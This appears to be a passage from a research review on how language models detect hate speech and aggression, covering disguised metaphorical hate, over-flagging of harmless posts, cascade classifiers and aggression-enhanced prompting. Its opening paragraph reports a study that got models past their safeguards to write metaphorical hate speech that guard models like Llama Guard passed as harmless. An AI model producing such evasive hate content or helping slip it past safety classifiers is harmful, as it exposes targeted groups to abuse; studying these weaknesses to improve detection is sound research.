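Language models can miss hostile metaphors and still be too suspicious of harmless posts. In *Sheep’s Skin, Wolf’s Deeds*, presented at the ACL conference in July 2025, Zeng, Yang and colleagues got language models to write metaphorical hate speech by circumventing their safeguards and steering their word choice with a small model that measures how metaphorical a text is. GPT-4o frequently misinterpreted the resulting texts, and the guard models ShieldGemma and Llama Guard often classified them as harmless.

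The results show that a model can help produce attacks that other models fail to recognise, but not how often people's own metaphors get past a model, because machines wrote these messages for the study. A possible remedy is to teach a model the strategies writers use to disguise hate. *Cracking the Code* (2025) defines six such strategies and reports that including them in a prompt, or in the vectors a model computes, improves detection in English and Chinese.

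Some language models have the opposite problem and flag text that isn't hateful. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that the models it tested were too sensitive when judging implicit hate speech, and that their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Llama Guard's many false alarms on Latent Hatred fit this finding, though the researchers counted any "unsafe" verdict as hate, including verdicts about other kinds of harm.

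Language models do not always behave this way. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged only 2% of the harmless ToxiGen statements and missed more than half of the hateful ones. Llama Guard's results differed just as much between datasets. It flagged harmless tweets from hate-group accounts in one but passed hostile metaphors in another. It may have flagged the tweets because they were about race and passed the metaphors because they disguised their subject.

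Smaller models in a larger system can also raise false alarms. A Chinese message in Wang and colleagues' test praised a gamer as a "maniac" whose skills were "sick". FAID classed the message as shallow and sent it to BERT, which labelled it hateful because of the rough words. The message never reached the LLM, so the LLM could not correct this familiar misreading of banter.

None of these studies reports how often a model wrongly flags irony. To measure this, researchers would need a test set with hostile and harmless irony labelled separately.

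### Aggression labels in prompts

One study, *Cyberbullying Detection via Aggression-Enhanced Prompting* (August 2025), uses LLMs to detect aggression, but as a step toward detecting cyberbullying. It used five aggression datasets and one cyberbullying dataset. Training language models on both tasks at once gave inconsistent results. The study then had a model predict whether a message was aggressive and added that prediction to the prompt for detecting cyberbullying. In preliminary results, this consistently did better than standard fine-tuning on cyberbullying alone.

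The result suggests that a prediction about aggression is useful for a related task. It does not show that the model can recognise covert aggression, because the improvement could come entirely from overt insults. If the first step misses a sarcastic attack, the prompt for the second step will include the false statement that the message is harmless.

A direct test on the overt, covert and non-aggressive labels would be fairly easy to run, since the TRAC test sets contain only about 900 to 1,300 posts each. It would have to try several prompts, because a survey, *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), warns that LLMs' predictions depend on the wording of the prompt, the version of the model and its settings. When Crescenzi and colleagues tested comments without headlines, changing only the language of the prompt from English to Italian raised recall on the same comments from 77%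 to 84%. That is a larger gain than some of the systems in this section got from added context.
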